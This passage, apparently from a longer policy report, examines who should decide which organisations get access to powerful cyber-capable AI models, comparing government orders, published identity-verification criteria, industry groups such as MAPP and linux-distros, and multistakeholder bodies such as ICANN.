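Trump's election gives his administration a mandate that Anthropic lacks, but it is less clear how much that mandate covers. Americans voted in November 2024, well over a year before the public had heard of Mythos. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so if voters authorised anything about AI, it was less government control.

Voters also cannot easily correct the list. Nobody votes on trusted partners alone, so a patient angry about Northfield's refusal has to weigh it against taxes, wars and every other issue. Two years into the term, voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, but the appointees who run the scheme kept their jobs. Voters cannot vote against Trump at the next presidential election either, because the Constitution bars him from a third elected term. Elections give a government a general right to govern, but its right to make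 a decision this specific needs three further supports, and it can have any one of them without the others.

The US government's claim to decide is stronger when a statute supports it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case is still the usual guide to presidential power. He reasoned that a president's authority is strongest when acting with the authority of Congress, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when defying Congress.

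The June letter probably belongs in Jackson's strongest category, at least on paper, because Commerce's controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed. It is less clear whether Congress meant that law to cover a chatbot on sale to hundreds of millions of people. No comparable law authorizes the selection of partners.

The second support is published criteria, and the administration has almost none to show. The third is judicial review, which is hardly better. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary review that federal courts give to agencies, although a company can still argue that a decision was unconstitutional. A refused hospital has no grounds to sue under the June order. Some lawyers and commentators have therefore turned to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's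 *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants test cases on whether making and using advanced AI is protected expression, and has asked who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring one. Northfield would be an awkward plaintiff, because its complaint is that it was left out of a programme, not that it was silenced.

The lack of a statute or court review matters much less if the scheme really is voluntary. A president can ask a company to cooperate without a statute, and a company that is free to refuse has less need of a court. If developers cannot refuse, the lack of a law is a serious defect.

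### The dispute over de facto licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before release and faces consequences for releasing without it. Critics with quite different politics think the United States now has such a system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day GPT-5.6 went to its 20 companies, described the order as a de facto, involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

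Adam Conner made the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He runs technology policy at the think tank, which is liberal and opposes Trump on most things. He admitted that no single step amounted to licensing but argued that together the steps did. Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI gave up its planned open launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". Conner reasoned that OpenAI, having seen what happened to its competitor, could hardly treat the government's request as optional.

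The account fits the GPT-5.6 episode well. The developer wanted to sell the model but waited from 26 June to 8 July for officials to agree before doing so. But Conner goes too far in calling the June directive a stark contradiction of section 3(c), which limits only section 3. The directive also doesn't show that the government punishes developers for declining to volunteer, since Anthropic itself says officials acted because of a suspected jailbreak. Conner has better evidence of hostility in the Defense Department's attempt, under way since February, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

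Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework also exempts open models. This supposed licensing system therefore looks like preapproval for a few leading companies that sell closed models, with no approval required for the rest.

Conner's more serious worry is that, under secret rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. He offered this as a hypothetical, and nobody has produced evidence of it. But if officials did make such a choice, neither the Democrats nor a court would have any published rule to hold them to.

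### The defence from urgency

The best defence of the administration is that it could not wait for Congress. Amodei, who opposed the June letter, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years a law may take. Conner agreed that the executive may sometimes have to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. John Locke defended rule by law and consent in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), but he also thought rulers needed "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without a law to direct them, because legislatures are too slow and no law can foresee every emergency.

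If officials had learned on 12 June that anyone could turn Fable 5 into a working attack tool with one sentence, they would have been right to cut off access that evening without first publishing draft rules for comment. But the government showed Anthropic very little evidence of such a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that practically nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Officials may know more than Stamos does, but someone outside the administration has to be able to check their evidence, even if in secret.

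Urgency also becomes a weaker justification over time. It justifies the 18 days of the June controls better than it justifies a framework that officials had two months to write and have since kept secret for four. It is even less relevant to eligibility. Officials may need to stop a dangerous model within hours, but they could have asked the public in June whether rural hospitals should come before large banks and settled the question by the autumn.

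### How the EU set out its powers

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, gives officials access to models under published rules. Article 91 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and information from the makers of general-purpose models. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether its maker is obeying the Act, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Office can request access through the company's software interface or by other means, including the source code, and must give its reasons.

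Under other articles, the Commission can fine companies and require them to restrict or recall a model. A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. On the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, one day after the deadline for the secret American framework.

The comparison shows that a government can inspect advanced models under public rules while keeping the test questions and the company's secrets confidential. It does not show that Europe has worked out how to choose defenders. Articles 91 and 92 do not cover early access, so a European hospital that wants Mythos cannot use them to get it. The Commission has also not yet used its powers on a model this sensitive, and a reasoned request with a deadline might be slower than a letter sent at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

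### What the new Congress may change

The outgoing Republican Congress declined to pass laws restricting AI. Democrats plan many AI bills once they take control in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed in late November, and one senator had proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

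Conner's suggestions would fill many of the gaps. Congress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, and each use of that power would trigger mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. That would deal with cases like Fable 5. To settle which defenders receive the capability, Congress would also have to list eligible organisations or set a rule for choosing them, and give refused applicants a way to appeal.

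Any such bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Until one becomes law, the selection of trusted partners rests on an executive order, which this president or the next can quickly rewrite.

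## The case for published criteria and identity checks

Anthropic and the White House both ended up with lists of chosen organisations. A gatekeeper could instead publish criteria and admit everyone who meets them. On this view, nobody has the right to hand-pick defenders, and the gatekeeper mostly checks whether applicants qualify.

### The argument from neutral rules

Two similar hospitals that meet the same published conditions should get the same answer, whoever they know. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that governments should act only under "rules fixed and announced beforehand", because people can then plan around the rules and officials have less room for favouritism. Although a company is not a government, its published conditions would help Northfield in the same way. Northfield could read them, put someone in charge of its login credentials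 before applying, and know which condition to dispute if it was refused.

Published criteria also scale better than case-by-case selection. Project Glasswing reached only a tiny fraction of the defenders Anthropic thinks will need such tools. No committee could weigh them all against each other, but software can check thousands of passports.

A pass mark also avoids ranking a hospital against a bank. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that one private company was deciding which critical systems to defend first, at the expense of people who never had a say. If every genuine defender gets access, nobody has to make that decision, but this only works while there is enough capacity for everyone who passes.

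OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request alone often does not show whether someone means to defend or attack. The test therefore examines the applicant.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened this programme as a pilot on 5 February. Its models refused fewer requests for help with security work from people who had proved their identity. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *14th April 2026*, people did this by submitting a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed. Teams that wanted more permissive models needed an invitation, so OpenAI still chose who reached the top level.

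On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and said it would automate more of the decisions over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

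The expansion added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse a program without its source code, which vendors usually keep private. Northfield could use such a model to examine its infusion pumps without waiting for the pump maker. But OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and said it would widen access gradually.

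Government agencies had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source cited in Axios's *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI has since added separate terms for government users, which forbid offensive operations.

OpenAI also warned customers with *zero data retention*, whose requests it does not keep, that they might not get the permissive models on the same terms. This is a sensible precaution, because an identity check does not show what someone does after passing it, and OpenAI cannot review requests it has not kept. But the precaution puts a hospital with strict privacy rules at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to its honesty.

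### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models, and OpenAI recommends it for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it.

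OpenAI built the test around the kind of request that Red exists to allow, so the gap overstates what an ordinary hospital loses. On another OpenAI test, which asks a model to find and report flaws in a body of code, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the Red model. Northfield could probably do most of its repairs with Blue, but Blue would not be enough for a researcher who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before a vendor will take it seriously.

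GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, went first to a limited number of Red customers, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). OpenAI said GPT-6 had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The owners had patched them all. Customers face extra identity and account-security checks, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often for risky requests.

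The published route has grown, but it still does not cover the newest and strongest models. OpenAI requires Red organisations to get separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and its latest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users.

### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in the spring as a way to apply for reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, alongside Glasswing's hand-picked list. In August, Anthropic said it would extend the programme to Mythos-class models, and it did so in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now offers Claude Mythos 5.1 at all three levels, so an independent researcher can apply for a Mythos-class model. Anthropic aims to answer applications or ask for more information within seven business days.

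| Level | Who can apply | Main hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Identity check and OpenAI's review; individuals also need a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations | A further approval for this model |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity, description of the work, security controls |
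| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Stricter security controls |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government |

### Where judgement returns

Criminals can pass identity checks too, so a gatekeeper who wants to know whether applicants defend anything has to look at their work and decide what counts as proof. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is not pass-or-fail, and it favours the pump maker over Northfield, as Anthropic's reasoning in April did.

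Anthropic is more open about its reasons for refusing. It considers the nature of the work, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether someone could divert the capability or a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, and publishing them helps applicants. But someone still has to decide which governments are likely to force a company to hand over access, which is close to the political judgement Anthropic faced when it chose partners itself.

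Judgement matters most at the highest tier of access, where places are scarce. If 400 organisations pass the test for a model that OpenAI will give to 50, the company needs another way to choose among them. A lottery or first-come, first-served would be neutral, but a lottery might leave out the maintainers of the Linux kernel. If OpenAI gives them priority because they matter more, it is using its own judgement to decide who gets access.

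Organisations that join Trusted Access also agree by contract that OpenAI may suspend or end their access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. OpenAI does need to cut off a hijacked account quickly, but these terms do not require it to explain its decision afterwards.

### Applicants without the right papers or an employer

Simple rules can be unfair to people in unusual circumstances. Anthropic does not accept student cards, employee badges or temporary paper IDs. OpenAI's checks are not available in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key.

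Many maintainers of open-source software have no employer to apply through, and neither company lets individuals apply above its lowest level, although OpenAI has made some exceptions for Red. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting corporate accounts protects firms that can afford the contracts and leaves independent maintainers to deal with the flaws that other people's tools find. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, and maintainers can apply for credits. However, a volunteer who receives credits still lacks the company that Red requires.

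Applicants' reports suggest that the automated part also goes wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described passing the ID check and still being told that the account might be ineligible. A colleague on the same team got in after a few tries, and Anthropic had accepted the researcher at once. If that account is right, similar applicants were treated differently. An applicant in South Korea, which OpenAI supports, wrote in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that they were blocked after repeatedly failing to photograph a national ID. The applicant then obtained an electronic passport but could no longer start a check.

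People tend to post on forums when something has gone wrong, so these threads cannot show how often that happens. But OpenAI admits that it removed some people's Blue access because of a technical issue in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### Recourse after a refusal

OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Some applicants can try again if the system allows it, but support ruled out both retries and appeals in one reply in the researcher's thread. The company has good reason to hide some of its fraud signals, since criminals who knew them could avoid them. But that does not explain why staff cannot look at the passport of an applicant whose camera failed.

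Anthropic's identity-check page mentions appeals, so a person who fails the check may be able to have the decision reviewed. Its programme page lists reasons for rejecting organisations but describes no way to challenge a refusal.

A US security clearance also gives access to something the government considers dangerous in the wrong hands, but the procedure for refusing one is very different. *ISCR Case No. 25-00431* (Hogan, 2026) concerned someone who applied in October 2024 and had no lawyer. The government sent the applicant a written statement of reasons, and an administrative judge ruled against the applicant in March 2026, almost 17 months after the application. Few defenders could wait that long for a model whose head start lasts about a year. Giving a one-sentence reason and having a different employee review the decision would take far less time, and would catch mistakes like the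 blocked passport.

### What error rates cannot settle

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones, so it admits 10 malicious applicants and refuses 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The check works fairly well, since only about one in a thousand of the people it admits is malicious. But about 85% of the people it refuses are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones.

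The 5% is also an average, and the mistaken refusals can be concentrated in one group. Suppose the system reads the documents of 500 honest applicants badly and refuses 300 of them. The other 195 refusals fall on the remaining 9,400 honest applicants. The same rule then refuses 60% of the first group and about 2% of the second.

Suppose the gatekeeper tightened the check so that it stopped 99% of malicious applicants but refused 20% of honest ones. It would admit one malicious applicant and refuse 1,980 honest ones. Compared with the first check, it would keep out nine more attackers and 1,485 more defenders, or 165 defenders for each additional attacker.

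Alternatively, the gatekeeper could keep the first check and add an appeal. If everyone it refused appealed, and reviewers cleared 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones, 396 more defenders and nine more attackers would get in, or 44 defenders for each attacker.

The best arrangement depends on how many defenders must be refused before the flaws they leave unfixed do as much harm as one admitted attacker. A gatekeeper who puts that number at 30 should add the appeal, one who says 100 should keep the original check, and one who says 300 should tighten it. Evidence can narrow the range. For instance, an attacker gains much less from Blue than from Red, so a looser check makes sense for Blue. But the victims of an attack and the patients of an undefended hospital are usually different people, and no identity check can determine how much risk one group should bear for the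 other's sake.

Somebody has to choose a number that trades off misuse against refusals of honest applicants, even if nobody states it. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the checks will not prevent all misuse, but does not estimate how much will get through or how many honest applicants OpenAI is prepared to refuse. A published rule still has a large advantage over a private list, because people can argue about one number that applies to every applicant, provided the gatekeeper publishes that number too.

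## The case for industry groups with shared rules

A group of firms and maintainers could decide together how to balance the risk of misuse against the risk of mistaken refusals. Its members would write common rules, vet newcomers and remove anyone who broke them. Security teams have long shared details of unpatched flaws this way, under an *embargo*, a promise to keep them secret until an agreed date.

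### The argument from peer vetting

Peers know things about an applicant that an identity check misses. A Debian engineer, for example, can look up whether the applicant's project usually fixes its flaws in three days or three months.

Members also have a reason to check one another, because one careless member can expose them all. In June, about 20 companies wrote in an open letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that every additional party that holds an unpatched flaw raises the odds of a leak.

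In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that such self-policing can last, using examples of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had run for generations. The durable ones had clear membership, rules that users helped to write, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. But Ostrom deliberately left out cases in which a group could seriously harm outsiders or form a cartel, and defenders who control access to a hacking tool could do both.

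Shared rules would also stop attackers from applying to one developer after another until one admits them. The earlier check admits 10 of 100 malicious applicants and refuses 495 of 9,900 honest ones. If two developers each run it on all these applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, 19 malicious applicants get into at least one programme, while only about 25 honest ones get into neither. Compared with two separate checks, a single shared check therefore keeps out nine more attackers, but also about 470 more defenders.

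In practice the mistakes overlap, since a passport that fools one scanner may fool another, so the difference would be smaller. But under a common standard, someone OpenAI refuses would lose the second chance they now have at Anthropic, so a group that binds rivals needs a working appeals process more than either company does alone.

A group can also coordinate repairs, which separate access programmes do badly. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Monthly reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, rose from about nine to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Quincy Castro, security chief at the software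 company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks were using frontier models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday each month. Its Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of the flaws beforehand, so that they can block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the patches. The programme binds competing firms to one set of rules about dangerous information, although Microsoft runs it alone and the partners do not govern themselves.

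Microsoft requires partners to sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products or services that protect its customers, build their own protections from the data, and disclose any duty to report flaws to a third party. Partners may not sell tools for attacking networks, including the penetration-testing tools that companies use to test their own defences. A gatekeeper for dual-use models could not adopt this ban, because penetration testers are among the defenders who most need the models.

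Partners earn longer notice through good conduct. The lowest tier gets details six hours before the patches come out, the next gets them 24 hours before, and experienced partners who share threat data get them five days before. A fourth tier, by invitation, helps Microsoft test its guidance. Partners must report after 10 days and again after 30, with data on the protections they deployed.

The programme has still leaked. In 2012 Microsoft investigated a leak of confidential MAPP data and concluded that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Wee's *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure* announced DPTech's removal from the programme and tighter controls. MAPP came under suspicion again in 2021, during attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, according to TecnetOne's *Microsoft tightens security after SharePoint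 attacks linked to China*.

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft investigated whether a leak had helped them, then cut back early warnings to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Those partners now get six hours' notice and a general written description, but no longer get sample attack code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

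Microsoft punished DPTech for DPTech's own breach, but its 2025 limits apply to every partner that must by law report vulnerabilities to its government, including those that never leaked anything. Microsoft has a reason for this, because even an honest company may have no choice about reporting, and a group of peers vouching for its engineers wouldn't change that. But the limits also delay protection for the customers of careful Chinese firms, who had no say in the law or the limits.

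### The linux-distros list

Most people use Linux as a *distribution*, a complete operating system that a company or volunteer project assembles from open-source parts. When someone finds a serious flaw in one part, many distributions need the same fix at once. The private linux-distros mailing list lets their maintainers prepare it together. Its members include volunteer projects, such as Debian and Arch Linux, and teams from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

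Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* requires an applicant to have users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public oss-security mailing list, must vouch for the person applying. The application and its discussion appear on oss-security, where anyone can read them.

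Embargoes last at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. Members may use what they learn almost exclusively to fix their own distribution. They may not warn customers or colleagues elsewhere in their company, so Microsoft's Linux team may not warn the rest of Microsoft. When the embargo ends, whoever reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it.

At least one applicant has accepted a rejection under these rules. In April 2014 the list's administrator, Alexander Peslyak, admitted Amazon's distribution but turned down Qlustar, a much smaller one, because he doubted that its users would benefit much. Qlustar's applicant, Roland (2014), thanked him for his "fair reasoning", said he could live with the decision and thought he might reapply. One gracious reply proves little about the list's fairness, but Roland was given reasons for his rejection, which Northfield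 never was.

The rules also leave room for judgement. They discourage distributions that merely rebuild another one, unless the applicant can justify an exception. In 2023, the company CIQ applied on behalf of Rocky Linux, which is rebuilt from Red Hat's code, and members argued over the application in public. Linderud (2023) of Arch Linux replied to one objection, that open community projects cannot keep an embargo without private controls. CIQ's team is now a member.

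Members are supposed to contribute work, and for a time many did not. In a 2017 message, someone signing as Alexander complained that nobody had taken responsibility for any of the six technical tasks or for five of the 13 administrative ones. Amazon, Oracle, SUSE and Ubuntu had no assigned task. By July 2025, five of the technical tasks and all the administrative ones had a named member responsible for them. These assignments are public, though they don't prove that members do the work.

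Peer enforcement was weaker against a party the list depended on. After a disagreement in 2022 with the team that handles Linux kernel flaws, Solar Designer (2022), as Peslyak is known online, wrote that people had "felt discouraged from enforcing the policy". Strict enforcement would have meant conflict with the kernel team and fewer reports. The current policy tells people to take kernel flaws to that team first and wait for a fix. A group that vetted users of AI models would have the same trouble disciplining a developer that could withdraw its model.

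| | MAPP | linux-distros |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published | Published, with a deadline for fixes |
| Who admits members | Microsoft | The administrator, after public discussion |
| Response to a leak | Microsoft investigates and can remove the partner | The member must alert the reporter and the list, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another |
| Expulsion | Possible for partners that miss the programme's minimum objectives | No published procedure |
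| Appeal | None published | None published, but applicants can reapply |

MAPP's published criteria bind Microsoft very little, because *MAPP Criteria* reserves membership decisions to the company's "sole discretion". Microsoft's discretion looks much like Anthropic's or OpenAI's control over access. The linux-distros list is better evidence for peer vetting, because outsiders can compare its decisions with its rules.

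The list's approach does not carry over neatly to AI models. A leaked flaw stops being useful as people patch it, but someone with a stolen login to a powerful model can keep finding new flaws until someone notices. The list also has about 20 members, who know one another's work, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools. Vouching would work better for the volunteer maintainers who cannot reach the higher access levels without an employer, because their peers already know what they have fixed.

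### Akrites, Gold Eagle and the Frontier Model Forum

When Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in August, it named two joint efforts it supports to fix vulnerabilities: Akrites, an industry group, and Gold Eagle, which is not one.

The non-profit Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June. Its founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Citi, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. They share a response team that collects reports of flaws in critical open-source software, works with maintainers on fixes, and coordinates when to disclose the flaws. Organisations that give engineers or money may join. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member supplies one to 10 engineers and pays for one of three membership levels. Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, had already received thousands of reports, about 30% of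 them duplicates.

The Linux Foundation hosts Akrites, but the group's launch announcement did not explain how members make decisions or settle disputes. Akrites' first money came from the foundation's Alpha-Omega fund. AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had together put $12.5 million into that fund and a sister organisation. The developers are therefore helping to fund a body that might have to check them.

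Some open-source developers feared that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" and publish its own fixes whenever a project was too slow. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that Akrites would take that role only when a critical package has no active maintainer. That answers the fear as long as someone other than Akrites can dispute its claim that a quiet volunteer is inactive.

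In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. It is part of the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its member officials, including the director of the NSA. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says that Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts, not replace them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Companies and open-source groups take part, but the White House did not name them at the launch or explain how others could join.

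The security company Luta Security warns that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities is a convenient target, and asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". The warning also applies to Akrites.

Akrites handles flaws and patches and has no announced role in deciding who gets a model. The same is true of Gold Eagle, apart from the disputed report that Glasswing and Daybreak partners need approval under it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, share information about safety and security risks, but the forum has no publicly known part in choosing defenders. Developers could use it to agree on access, though it would be an awkward choice because its members sell the models.

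### Cartel risk and competition law

Suppose CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sat on a committee that decided which security companies could use Mythos, and a start-up whose product competes with both applied. The two companies might refuse it because its login security is poor or because they would lose customers to it, and the refusal letter could be the same in either case.

The US Supreme Court has ruled on groups like this that excluded other businesses. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), it ruled against bylaws that helped newspapers keep their competitors out of the news agency. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a shop without a hearing was not automatically illegal. Such an expulsion becomes much more suspect when the group has market power or sole control of something its rivals need to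 compete.

The linux-distros list controls each secret for two weeks at most, but a group that controlled the only access to the strongest models would be much closer to the kind the Court worried about. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. That statement should reassure Akrites members who share reports of flaws, but it would not protect rivals who agreed on which customers to refuse.

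Companies can reduce the legal risk by keeping competitors out of individual decisions. An applicant's direct rivals could leave the review of its security to engineers from a bank or a volunteer project. Each developer could also be allowed to admit applicants the group had refused. This would restore those applicants' second chance, but the group would no longer bind its members to one standard.

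### Small firms and the public

Akrites requires each member to contribute at least one engineer, in addition to any fee. That would take a quarter of Northfield's security staff but only a tiny share of Citi's.

Northfield can benefit from Akrites without joining, because Akrites sends its fixes back to the original projects for everyone to use. Other coalitions may leave outsiders further behind. Red Hat and IBM's Project Lightwell aims to serve Red Hat's business customers. Athena, a group of about two dozen companies led by Chainguard, plans to rebuild affected projects in hardened form before it makes their flaws public, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). If members or paying customers got the hardened versions first, everyone else would run the vulnerable ones in the meantime.

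Supporters of industry groups reply that open entry rules and outside observers would reduce these problems. They have good evidence that small firms can be included. Membership of the linux-distros list requires work and a record of prompt fixes instead of money, and its members include volunteer projects as well as some of the world's largest companies. An access group could similarly accept an hour of patch review a week in place of a full-time engineer.

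Observers would help most with the cartel problem. Without seeing any unpatched flaws, a competition official or a hospital association could read the reasons for each refusal and check whether the group treated members' rivals differently from everyone else. Peslyak's list was meant to be even more open, with all its private messages published after a delay, but this has not happened for technical reasons.

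The public's absence is harder to fix. Members consent to a group's rules when they join, which gives the group a fair claim to discipline them, but Northfield's patients never agreed to those rules. An observer can report a bad decision but cannot change it. Engineers can also be skilled at repairing software without knowing whether a hospital should come before a bank, so a group of peers has a much better claim to judge whether an applicant is competent than to decide whose systems should be safe first.

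## The case for multistakeholder bodies

Engineers have no more right than anyone else to decide whether a hospital should receive a capability before a bank, but they could share that decision with the people it affects. In a *multistakeholder body*, companies, governments, engineers and civil society organisations (such as charities, patients' associations and digital-rights groups) make decisions together. Bodies of roughly this kind have run parts of the internet for decades, so we can examine their record.

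### The argument from shared procedure

Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House all choose which defenders get access under US law. When the Commerce Department shut out foreign nationals on 12 June, neither a hospital in Seoul nor its government had anywhere to object. A multistakeholder body could give both a seat. If developers agreed by contract to follow its decisions, the same rules would apply to applicants everywhere.

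Northfield's patients would not have elected this body, just as they did not elect Anthropic. Its supporters would say its authority comes from how it makes decisions. People have a reason to accept a rule they dislike if someone with their interests could object before the body adopted it, received a proper answer and can still appeal. Buchanan and Keohane proposed a similar standard for global institutions.

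Schmidt's claim that good procedure cannot make up for missing input or poor results is a serious objection to multistakeholder bodies. The best reply is that multistakeholder procedure includes input because affected groups help write the rules, but this depends on whether the delegates represent those groups. Patients in general do not choose the head of a patients' association, and a hospital's delegate may care more about hospitals than about the power grid they depend on.

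### What Anthropic suggested in April

In April, Anthropic suggested an independent body that would bring together private and public organisations to continue large-scale cybersecurity projects, but it did not suggest that this body should choose who gets Mythos. Anthropic worked with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government before widening Glasswing in June, but its notice did not mention the independent body again.

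*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay whose author helped to design Meta's Oversight Board, went further and proposed turning Glasswing into an industry-wide body with its own board and funding. Drawing on the nuclear and securities industries, it argued that self-governance needs independent experts, broad participation, consequences for staying out, and regulators, insurers or courts to back its judgements. Part of this would need no new law, because the US Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that publicly adopt a code and then break it. But the essay is mainly about checking models before release and restoring trust in the industry, and it leaves open which hospital or bank should get a model first.

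### ICANN after US oversight

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in Los Angeles, coordinates internet names. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the number of the right machine. This works worldwide only if everyone relies on the same master list of endings, such as .org and .uk, which ICANN looks after.

The US Commerce Department oversaw ICANN for its first 18 years. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would hand its oversight role to a global multistakeholder community, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). The government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016 (ICANN, 2016). NTIA, the Commerce agency in charge, called the handover the final step in a commitment that three administrations had supported.

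With the contract gone, the Empowered Community took over the job of keeping ICANN's board in check. It is made up of five groups that represent generic domain names, country domains, the registries that hand out internet addresses, governments and individual users. ICANN (2017) lists the community's nine powers, which include rejecting budgets, removing directors and recalling the whole board. The groups are organised under California law so that they can enforce these powers in court.

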